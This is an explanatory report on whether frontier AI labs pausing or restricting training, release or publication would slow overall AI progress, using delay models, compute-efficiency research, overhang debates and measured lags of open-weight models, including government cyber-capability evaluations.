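# Can AI progress be slowed when the knowledge is spread across many research communities?

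## The question, and where the knowledge to build advanced AI is held

A handful of companies, the frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A much larger number of developers follow behind them, including rival companies (many of them Chinese), university groups and volunteer projects. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government in July 2026 to back an international framework for pacing AI development. Most such proposals would affect the frontier labs first. People disagree about what the other developers would do next, and how much the proposals would slow AI as a whole depends on that response.

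One side expects that if the frontier labs stop, others will soon do the same work. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic, the frontier lab that develops the Claude models, takes a softer line in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), where it wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down. But it argued that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a coordinated one, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

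The other side argues that followers advance because the leaders do. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, call AI knowledge "leaky" and argue that racing ahead often speeds competitors up. They contrast AI with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that outsiders struggle to copy. An older forum post, *How to think about slowing AI*, likewise assumes that one lab's progress tends to boost the others. *America First*, an essay that appeared just after the July petition, applies the idea to restrictions. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, then slowing the public American models might slow the rest of the world without any treaty. *America First* calls this speculation and grants that Chinese teams have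 pioneered techniques that American labs now use. It also notes that some people argue both ways, saying that China would overtake a slower America and that Chinese models are largely derived from American ones.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service or not at all. The research institute Epoch AI, on its *Open-weight models* page, puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Both sides can cite this gap, because it would be this small whether followers did their own research nearly as fast as the leaders or copied everything a few months late.

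The capability lag is the time since the frontier first reached a follower's current level. The independent rate is a separate measure of how fast followers would advance if nothing new came from the frontier labs, as a share of those labs' speed before they stopped. A follower with a lag of four months would need eight months to reach the point where the leaders stopped if its independent rate were one half, and forty months if it were one tenth. Test scores give a reasonable estimate of the lag, but nobody has observed the independent rate because the frontier labs have never all stopped.

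The independent rate may also depend on motive, since a company that follows others because it costs less could put more money into original research if it had nobody left to follow. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". A reply, Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objects that too much of the argument rests on that description.

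### How developers build a model

The leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight or parameter. A model gains its abilities through training, not from programmers writing them by hand. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into stages, of which pre-training and post-training produce most of what a model can do.

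In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the network learns the patterns in them. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Reinforcement learning has become more important with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

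Distillation is a cheaper way to get some of the same abilities. A developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, distinguishes a strict and a loose sense of the word. In the strict sense, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, which a closed model's developer need not reveal. In the loose sense, which is now the common one, the student learns from the teacher's finished answers, which a paying customer can collect. Both kinds need a teacher, so distillation cannot directly take a developer past the best existing model, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

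Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the final training run is only part of that. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their research and training compute for experiments, partly because developers have to test whether a method that works in a small model still works in a large one. A developer who can learn which experiments succeed without running them therefore saves a great deal of compute.

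### Who holds the ingredients

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, is the easiest ingredient to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide. Google DeepMind's, for example, runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Developers that trail the leaders have far less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

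Even so, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date. Likely uses of the rest include recommender systems, image and biology models, work by smaller language-model developers, and running open-weight models. The frontier share is rising. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute each year, while the world triples its own, would hold about 80% within five years.

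The companies that train AI also don't always own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI found, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. If a rule stopped those two labs from training, the chips' owners could rent them to somebody else.

Chinese developers face a tighter supply of chips. US export controls restrict what they can buy, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The same page has trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad through cloud services.

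Methods are harder to measure. Many are published and open to anyone who can read them. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, came from a paper that Google published in 2017. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that China leads the world in AI publications and citations. But the number of unpublished methods has been growing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the same index, reports that 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. Companies made more than 90% of that year's notable models, so university researchers mostly have to study the best ones from outside.

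Training data is also only partly public. Any developer with enough money can gather raw text from the web, but filtering it into good training material takes skill and labour, and companies keep much of the result private. They also learn from their users. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and no university group gets feedback on a similar scale.

Know-how is practical skill that people learn by doing and pass on more easily in person than through papers. An engineer who has seen a large training run fail may recognise the early signs the next time, without ever having written them down. When staff leave, they take this knowledge with them, so frontier labs pay heavily to keep them. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. People still move, for example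 from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, and from universities into industry. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though Stanford HAI found that the number moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017.

Finished models also contain knowledge, and releasing their weights lets others use it. A group that could never afford pre-training can start from someone else's base model and do only the post-training. Most open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, have kept their training data and much of their code private. A few projects share more, such as BigScience, an international collaboration of volunteer researchers, which released its BLOOM model with data and code, subject to some limits on use.

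The companies that release open-weight models change from year to year. Alibaba now keeps its best models closed, and Meta has wavered on whether to open its newest ones. Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek's success, and OpenAI, a frontier lab, released two open-weight models in August 2025. The supply of such models depends on a few companies' business decisions as well as on what they can build.

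### What a restriction could target

A limit on training would directly restrict the most advanced training runs, perhaps by capping the compute in a single run or halting runs above some level of capability. Developers below the threshold could carry on as before, and leading developers could continue their smaller experiments unless the rule covered those too. The limit would also be hard to enforce because, as Anthropic puts it, training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

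A limit on release lets labs keep training models but keeps the results in-house. Followers then have no teacher model for distillation and no demonstration that a new capability is possible. The leaders' own research need not slow, which is why *America First* suggests that coordinated pacing of public models could preserve the American lead. The timing of such a rule is critical for open-weight models, because hosting sites can take a model down but nobody can recall the copies already saved.

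Limits on publishing methods work more slowly, by reducing the knowledge that everyone shares. The forum post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* argues that strong American rules on large training runs would slow the United States itself, whereas restrictions on publishing research and sharing weights would slow foreign developers more.

Controls on movement apply to chips and people. Chips are physical objects, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so governments have an obvious place to intervene. People are harder to control because researchers who change employers take know-how with them that publication rules don't cover.

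These measures can serve two aims. The first is to slow improvement in the best model anywhere, which matters most to people who fear that a future system will escape human control. The second is to delay wide access to a given capability, which matters most to people who fear misuse by criminals or hostile states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had something close to the second aim in mind when he spoke of giving society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels" in an interview that Axios quoted.

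A measure can slow the frontier without delaying public access to advanced AI, or the reverse. If the frontier labs stopped training tomorrow, the best model would not improve for a time, but other developers would keep catching up, and today's most advanced capabilities would still reach the public. If the labs kept training but withheld their models, the frontier would keep advancing in private, though wide access might come later. Access is also a matter of degree, and can extend to running a model on one's own computer. Epoch AI has found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's earlier performance within about a year.

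### How followers keep up

Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists three ways in which developers with little compute can stay close to those with much more:

1. They can invent better algorithms and improve their data faster than the leaders do.
2. They can replicate the leaders' innovations, with the help of gossip, new recruits from the leading labs, or reconstruction from public information.
3. They can use the leaders' models, above all by training on their outputs.

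Only invention could take a follower past the frontier, though the other two might bring it close enough to try. Ho adds that a method can narrow the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than those with a lot. If both gain equally, a developer with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. The leaders also read the followers' papers and study their open-weight models.

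If the frontier labs stopped, the three routes would be affected differently. Followers could continue to invent, as fast as their own compute and talent allowed. Training on the leaders' outputs would bring them towards the level of the last model they could access, but no further. They could also keep replicating methods that the leaders had already shown to be possible, until they ran out of them.

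## What theory says about stopping a leader who is being followed

A simple model, with values invented for illustration only, shows how the capability lag and the independent rate combine. Suppose the frontier advances steadily, so that capability can be measured in months of frontier progress, and followers trail it by L months. If every frontier lab then freezes, followers can still copy the leaders' earlier work, so they continue at their old speed and reach the frozen level after L months. After that, they have nobody to copy and advance at the independent rate, r.

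Now take the level that the frontier would have reached X months after the freeze. Followers spend L months getting to the frozen level and X/r months covering the rest. Without the freeze, the frontier would have got there in X months. The level therefore arrives late by

L + X(1/r − 1) months.

The table uses a lag of four months, which is about what Epoch AI estimates for open-weight models, and a level that the leaders were twelve months from reaching when they stopped.

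| Independent rate (r) | Delay before anyone reaches the level | Delay before followers reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | none |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 40 months | 36 months |

The times in the right-hand column are four months shorter because followers would have arrived four months after the leaders anyway. That column matters most to people who worry about wide access, while the middle column matters to people who worry about the best model anywhere.

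A short lag alone does not show that a restriction would be futile. The lag adds a fixed number of months to the delay, whereas the effect of r grows with X. At r = 0.5, doubling the lag to eight months adds four months, while halving r instead adds 24 months. Anyone who argues that a pause would gain only four months because the lag is four months is assuming that r = 1.

The arithmetic also assumes that followers copy at full speed until they reach the frozen level. If the leaders withdrew their models and stopped publishing, followers might have to cover the first four months at their independent rate too. The delay would then be (L + X)/r − X, or 20 months instead of 16 at r = 0.5.

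If frontier labs slow to a share s of their old speed instead of stopping, followers overtake them in the long run only if r exceeds s. The world's pace then settles at r, however slowly the old leaders move. If r is below s, followers stay close behind and the best model improves at the leaders' reduced pace. Suppose that r is 0.5, the leaders slow to a quarter of their old speed, and followers start four months behind and catch up at full speed. The followers take the lead after about five months. The level the leaders would have reached in twelve months at their old speed then arrives just under 15 months late, compared with 16 months late under a complete freeze.

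A constant r is probably the least realistic part of the model. The rate could fall as followers use up their reserve of ideas, or rise as they take over the leaders' customers, staff and rented chips. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives some idea of how fast customers might move. It tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models, and finds that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival companies take four fifths of the loss. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly than buyers on OpenRouter, who can switch easily. The decline also depends on how fast rivals improve, so a frozen lab would lose its revenue more slowly if r were low.

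*America First* calls for measuring what proportion of a non-US lab's release derives from the public capabilities of US models, which would help to estimate r. The estimate would probably be too low, because a lab that now borrows most of its progress could do more of its own research once it had nothing left to borrow.

### Does the gap close by itself?

Followers can advance without the leaders partly because a given capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given amount spent on training compute. It improves when chips deliver more computation per dollar and when algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and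 $5 in 2021.

Better compute efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of capability (the access effect) and raises the level each developer can reach on its existing budget (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, who gain the same capability one after another. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has moved well beyond it. Large investors therefore stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s.

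A freeze would stop the frontier labs from benefiting from the performance effect but leave the access effect running for everyone else. The strength of the access effect would depend on where the improvements came from. Pilz and colleagues start with the simple assumption that all developers share them equally, then relax it because leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret. Secrecy could point to a high or a low r. Followers would lose little in a freeze if they have been managing without the leaders' newest methods, but a lot if those methods have been reaching them through former employees.

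*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper from MIT, examines whether the gap between large and small developers should close in the long run. It compares a leader whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8 a year). The paper compares their models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls towards a floor as compute rises, with diminishing returns. Under the scaling law it uses, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

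The gap in loss starts at zero, widens while the leader pulls away, and then shrinks as the leader nears the floor and the small developer catches up. With these values, the gap peaks a little over three years after the small budget was enough to train a leading model. With an older scaling law, the peak comes at about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the advantage is large a possible "governance window", when rules can target a few organisations before similar capabilities become ubiquitous.

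A small developer can fall further behind the leader in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. At these growth rates, the leader's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows 14-fold a year and the small developer's grows about fourfold, so the small developer needs almost two years to match one year of the leader's growth. After ten years it would be nearly five years behind, though the gap in loss would be less than half its peak. Real open-weight developers have stayed much closer than that, which suggests that they differ from this small developer in important ways, such as having growing budgets and access to the leaders' models.

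The same growth rates give a rough estimate of the independent rate for a developer on a fixed budget, although Gundlach and colleagues do not calculate it. Assuming capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, such a developer moves at about 0.52 times the leader's speed if algorithms keep improving as before, and about 0.13 times if only hardware improves. In the worked example above, these rates imply delays of about 15 months and about seven years. Followers with growing budgets would move faster in both cases. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress would continue without the frontier labs.

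Gundlach and colleagues present mixed evidence for convergence. Among models in a fixed price band, the best score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, moved closer to the best score overall. When they compared models of a fixed size, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. They are also unsure whether the theory applies to reinforcement learning or to training on data generated by models. The theory assumes that models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, so there is a limit to what they can learn.

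Some of the same researchers have since qualified the conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability. It calls a measure "meek" if the difference between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero even though their compute grows at different exponential rates, and "mighty" if it does not. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, since both developers end up close to the limit. Under mild conditions, an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That double logarithm rises by only about 0.7 when compute goes from 10^10 to 10^20 operations, and hardly any useful quantity grows more slowly than that.

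Closely related measures can fall on opposite sides of this line. Suppose a task has many steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish with a given reliability. As both developers improve, their error rates converge on zero, but the gap between the lengths of task they can handle grows. An engineer who checks a coding assistant's work every few hours will eventually see little difference between the two models, while one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will still prefer the leader's.

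How much restrictions help therefore depends on the kind of harm. If most of the danger arises once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, small developers will eventually reach that threshold, and Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on compute can only delay them. If the danger depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, or on outwitting an active defender, a lead in compute may remain valuable.

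However, their result is about the very long run. They accept that followers could slow down substantially if frontier labs kept their innovations secret, but convergence still follows as long as shared progress does not stop completely. The theorem holds whether r is 0.5 or 0.05, but in the worked example, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the delay from 16 months to about 19 years.

### Who a restriction delays

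The delay formula treats followers as a single group, but a restriction may delay some of them much longer than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a laboratory that has finished a dual-use model, one that can be used for both harm and good, and must decide whether to release its weights. If it withholds them, two groups look for substitutes. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, want the capability for attacks, while defenders, including the many volunteers and organisations that maintain software, want it for protection.

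Each group has several routes to a substitute, including its own research, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors or foreign developers. Commey treats each route as a random process with a constant chance of success per unit of time. The search ends when any route succeeds, so their rates add. A group with three routes, each with a rate of 0.3 a year, has a combined rate of 0.9 and waits about 13 months on average. Closing one route lengthens that wait to 20 months, whereas a group that had only that route would never get a substitute. A rule that blocks a single route therefore has the most effect on groups with few alternatives.

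On average, restriction delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries if and only if the adversaries' combined rate of obtaining a substitute is higher. Commey's baseline sets the rates at 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, an adversary would have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a defender a 50% chance. Commey assumed these rates, and lists the time each group actually needs among six quantities that remain unmeasured.

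Even if adversaries find substitutes faster, release may not be the better choice. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get the capability, so withholding can keep almost all of it from them. Release is also irreversible. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Releasing weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them and controlled access in 18%. Controlled access came out best in 8% with narrower ranges of values and 32% with wider ones, so these percentages mostly reflect the choice of ranges.

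Giving defenders access before a public release is another option, but it helps only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then works only 11% of the time.

In Commey's analysis, the laboratory has already built its model, so the results apply better to limits on release than to limits on training. The analysis also assumes that the groups search independently, with no shock that affects everyone at once. A freeze of all the frontier labs would be such a shock. It would slow every group's search for capabilities beyond the frozen level, probably most for groups that do little research themselves.

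### Compute overhang

The delay formula describes a permanent freeze. A common objection to a temporary freeze is compute overhang, the idea that hardware accumulates during a pause and progress jumps afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains the reasoning in its summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. A pause might slow algorithmic progress slightly, but chips would keep improving. When it ended, companies would rush to use the better hardware, and AI would improve in a sudden jump. People would lose the gradual progress that lets them find and fix problems in simpler systems. Nora Belrose, who took part in the debate, argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, so a pause that makes them more likely probably does net harm.

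Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, compares two simplified cases. In one, labs catch up after a pause to where they would have been without it. In the other, they resume at their old rate, so each month of pause delays progress by a month. Stein-Perlman thinks the real outcome would fall between these cases. For example, if labs made up half the delay from a 24-month pause, a 12-month delay would remain.

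Astral Codex Ten lists two objections to a short pause, that it creates an overhang and that it wastes the leader's advantage. These objections partly conflict, because a leader that can catch up with its old trend after the pause can regain much of its position, and if it can't catch up, there is little overhang to fear.

Estimates of the size of the jump vary widely. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 forum post, estimated the effect of a three-year pause. The commenter expected a 64-fold gain from better chips and another 64-fold gain from algorithms, which, together with larger budgets, would allow a training run about 32,000 times as large in effective terms. The growth rates in Gundlach and colleagues give only about 60-fold for chips and algorithms combined, mostly because the commenter assumed that chips' performance per dollar would quadruple every year.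 At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, the frontier would have grown about 2,700-fold over the same three years without a pause, so the 60-fold gain would recover roughly half of the missed progress on a logarithmic scale.

The post argues that a pause would reduce demand for everything AI development needs, including chips, research and skilled staff, so less would accumulate than current trends suggest. Commenters replied that Nvidia also sells chips for video games, that demand for running existing models would keep growing, and that a realistic pause would cap only the largest training runs while other research continued. Epoch AI's estimate that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute gives the commenters some support, though their share is rising.

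AI Impacts adds that labs learn by doing. A team would do better at a training run of 10^28 operations if it had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. A paused lab also misses the revenue and recruits that new models bring. An overhang matters only if a limit ends suddenly or labs evade it. A gradually rising ceiling on compute would release the extra hardware in steps, and measures that slow the spread of ideas or make compute more expensive do not create the problem in the same way.

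In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for historical precedents. The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress on the record stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engine technology continued to advance. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed, though speeds did not quite return to the earlier trend. Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift bans completely, and because investors and talented people leave a field under a ban. However, few technologies have gone through a long pause imposed from outside, so the search included few real tests.

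Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the World Wide Web spread quickly because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. This is a looser parallel, since no ban had held the web back, but it shows how fast a technology can spread when what it needs is already in place.

The overhang argument is strongest when everyone pauses. If only the frontier labs stop, followers can use new chips as they arrive. This raises r and shortens the delay, but it also makes the eventual jump smaller, because the best available model has kept improving.

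Plan A, a recent proposal from the AI Futures Project, would stop almost everyone. The United States and China would agree to pause software progress from about 2030 while deliberately continuing to build up compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Heninger's point that a pause reduces demand for hardware offers little reassurance here, because the plan itself calls for more hardware. Forethought accepts that the extra compute could help make AI safer, but warns that if the agreement broke down, that compute would dramatically speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software.

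## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Open-weight models are easier to measure than other followers because anyone can download them and run the same tests on them as on the leaders' public models. Estimates of their overall lag in 2026 range from about two to six months, and estimates for hacking skills go up to seven months. In the basic delay formula, each extra month of lag adds one month to the delay, so the choice of estimate changes the result by at most five months.

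### Epoch AI's method

Models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers), so Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 on this scale, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.

For an estimate that it published in May 2026, Epoch AI went through every day from 1 January to 28 May and took the same steps each time:

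1. It picked the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available that day.
2. It compared that model with the past leaders, meaning the models that had held the highest score of any kind at earlier dates.
3. It found the most recent date on which the leader was not significantly better than the open-weight model. The time since that date is the lag for the day.

The average over all days was four months.

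ECI scores are uncertain, so the third step needs a significance test. Epoch AI uses the bootstrap, which draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, with some repeated and others left out. Epoch AI then recalculates every model's score from the new set, and repeats the process many times. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the old leader in at least 5% of the sets.

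This rule is lenient, because a model can count as level with a leader that scores higher in 94 of 100 sets. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

The two rules can give different results for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old and scored about 153. K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release under the stricter rule. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model under the 5% rule.

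Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of eight, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The measured lag in months is much shorter partly because of the 5% rule.

In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI averaged over levels of capability instead of days, measuring how long open-weight models took to reach each level after closed ones did. The later figure of four months falls within that interval, so it is only weak evidence that the gap has widened.

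In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. The three-month average covers much of the same period, so the change of method probably explains part of the apparent fall. The lag also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model for several weeks in 2024.

### Counting from release dates

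In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) used a simpler method and a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. He made no allowance for uncertainty in the scores, so his rule is closer to Epoch AI's stricter one.

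| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

Llama 3.1 appears here as 71 days behind the frontier, though Epoch AI rated it level. It scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader at the time, and Epoch AI ignored a difference that small.

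The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between releases.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Moonshot was 52 days behind, counting from the announcement.

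These figures describe the best open-weight developer, and most others are further back. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro in early December. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, the measured lag could grow considerably without any change in what followers can do. Developers that keep their weights private are not necessarily closer to the frontier. Alibaba previewed its closed Qwen 3.6 Max on the day Kimi K2.6 came out, and Qwen scored slightly lower in Epoch AI's data.

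### The lag in hacking skills

The lag in dangerous skills matters for judging the risk of misuse, and several groups have measured it for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

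AISI also tested how well the models could attack simulated computer networks. One of these requires an attack of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than another closed model that was seven months older and had not led the field even when it was new.

AISI estimated from these results that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It gives the simulated networks less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not search for their best settings.

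AISI gave every model the same limit on the amount of text it could process, but a full-length network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the open-weight models, which might make up for some of the lag.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. In the July results, GLM-5.2 matched only models from before that jump, so the results could not show whether open-weight models would match the newest closed ones.

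Later tests suggest that followers did make it. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu's next model could build complete attacks by itself, five months after Mythos Preview did. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, but outside tests give similar lags. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a hacking version of the ECI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared those two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and the K3.1 Pro weights from November, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since its July estimate.

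Other results look much worse for open-weight models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. In one benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model is given a known flaw and must build a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

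These results are compatible with a lag of several months, because they measure the gap between a follower and the newest leaders in skill, not time. After a sharp jump at the frontier, a follower can score less than half as much as the leaders and still be only a few months behind.

A developer may also choose to release a model that is worse at hacking than one it could have built. Moonshot said it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). When developers do this, their lag on hacking overstates how far behind they are in general.

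### Why the estimates differ

The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI tests visual reasoning with photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score on this test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

Indexes that combine many skills can also disagree. In October, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index, as Franzen reports. In the same week, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The choice of index can therefore affect whether an open-weight model appears to have overtaken a flagship American one.

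The measured gap also depends on the age of the benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that all models shouldn't be measured with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era. On an old benchmark, trailing models may catch up only because the leaders are already near the maximum score. On a very hard new one, trailing models can seem far behind even if they will do well on it a few months later.

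Cloutier and colleagues also say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. By Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier and Kimi K3 was 95. If Cloutier and colleagues are right, the practical usefulness of open-weight models grew far more than the five-week reduction in their lag suggests.

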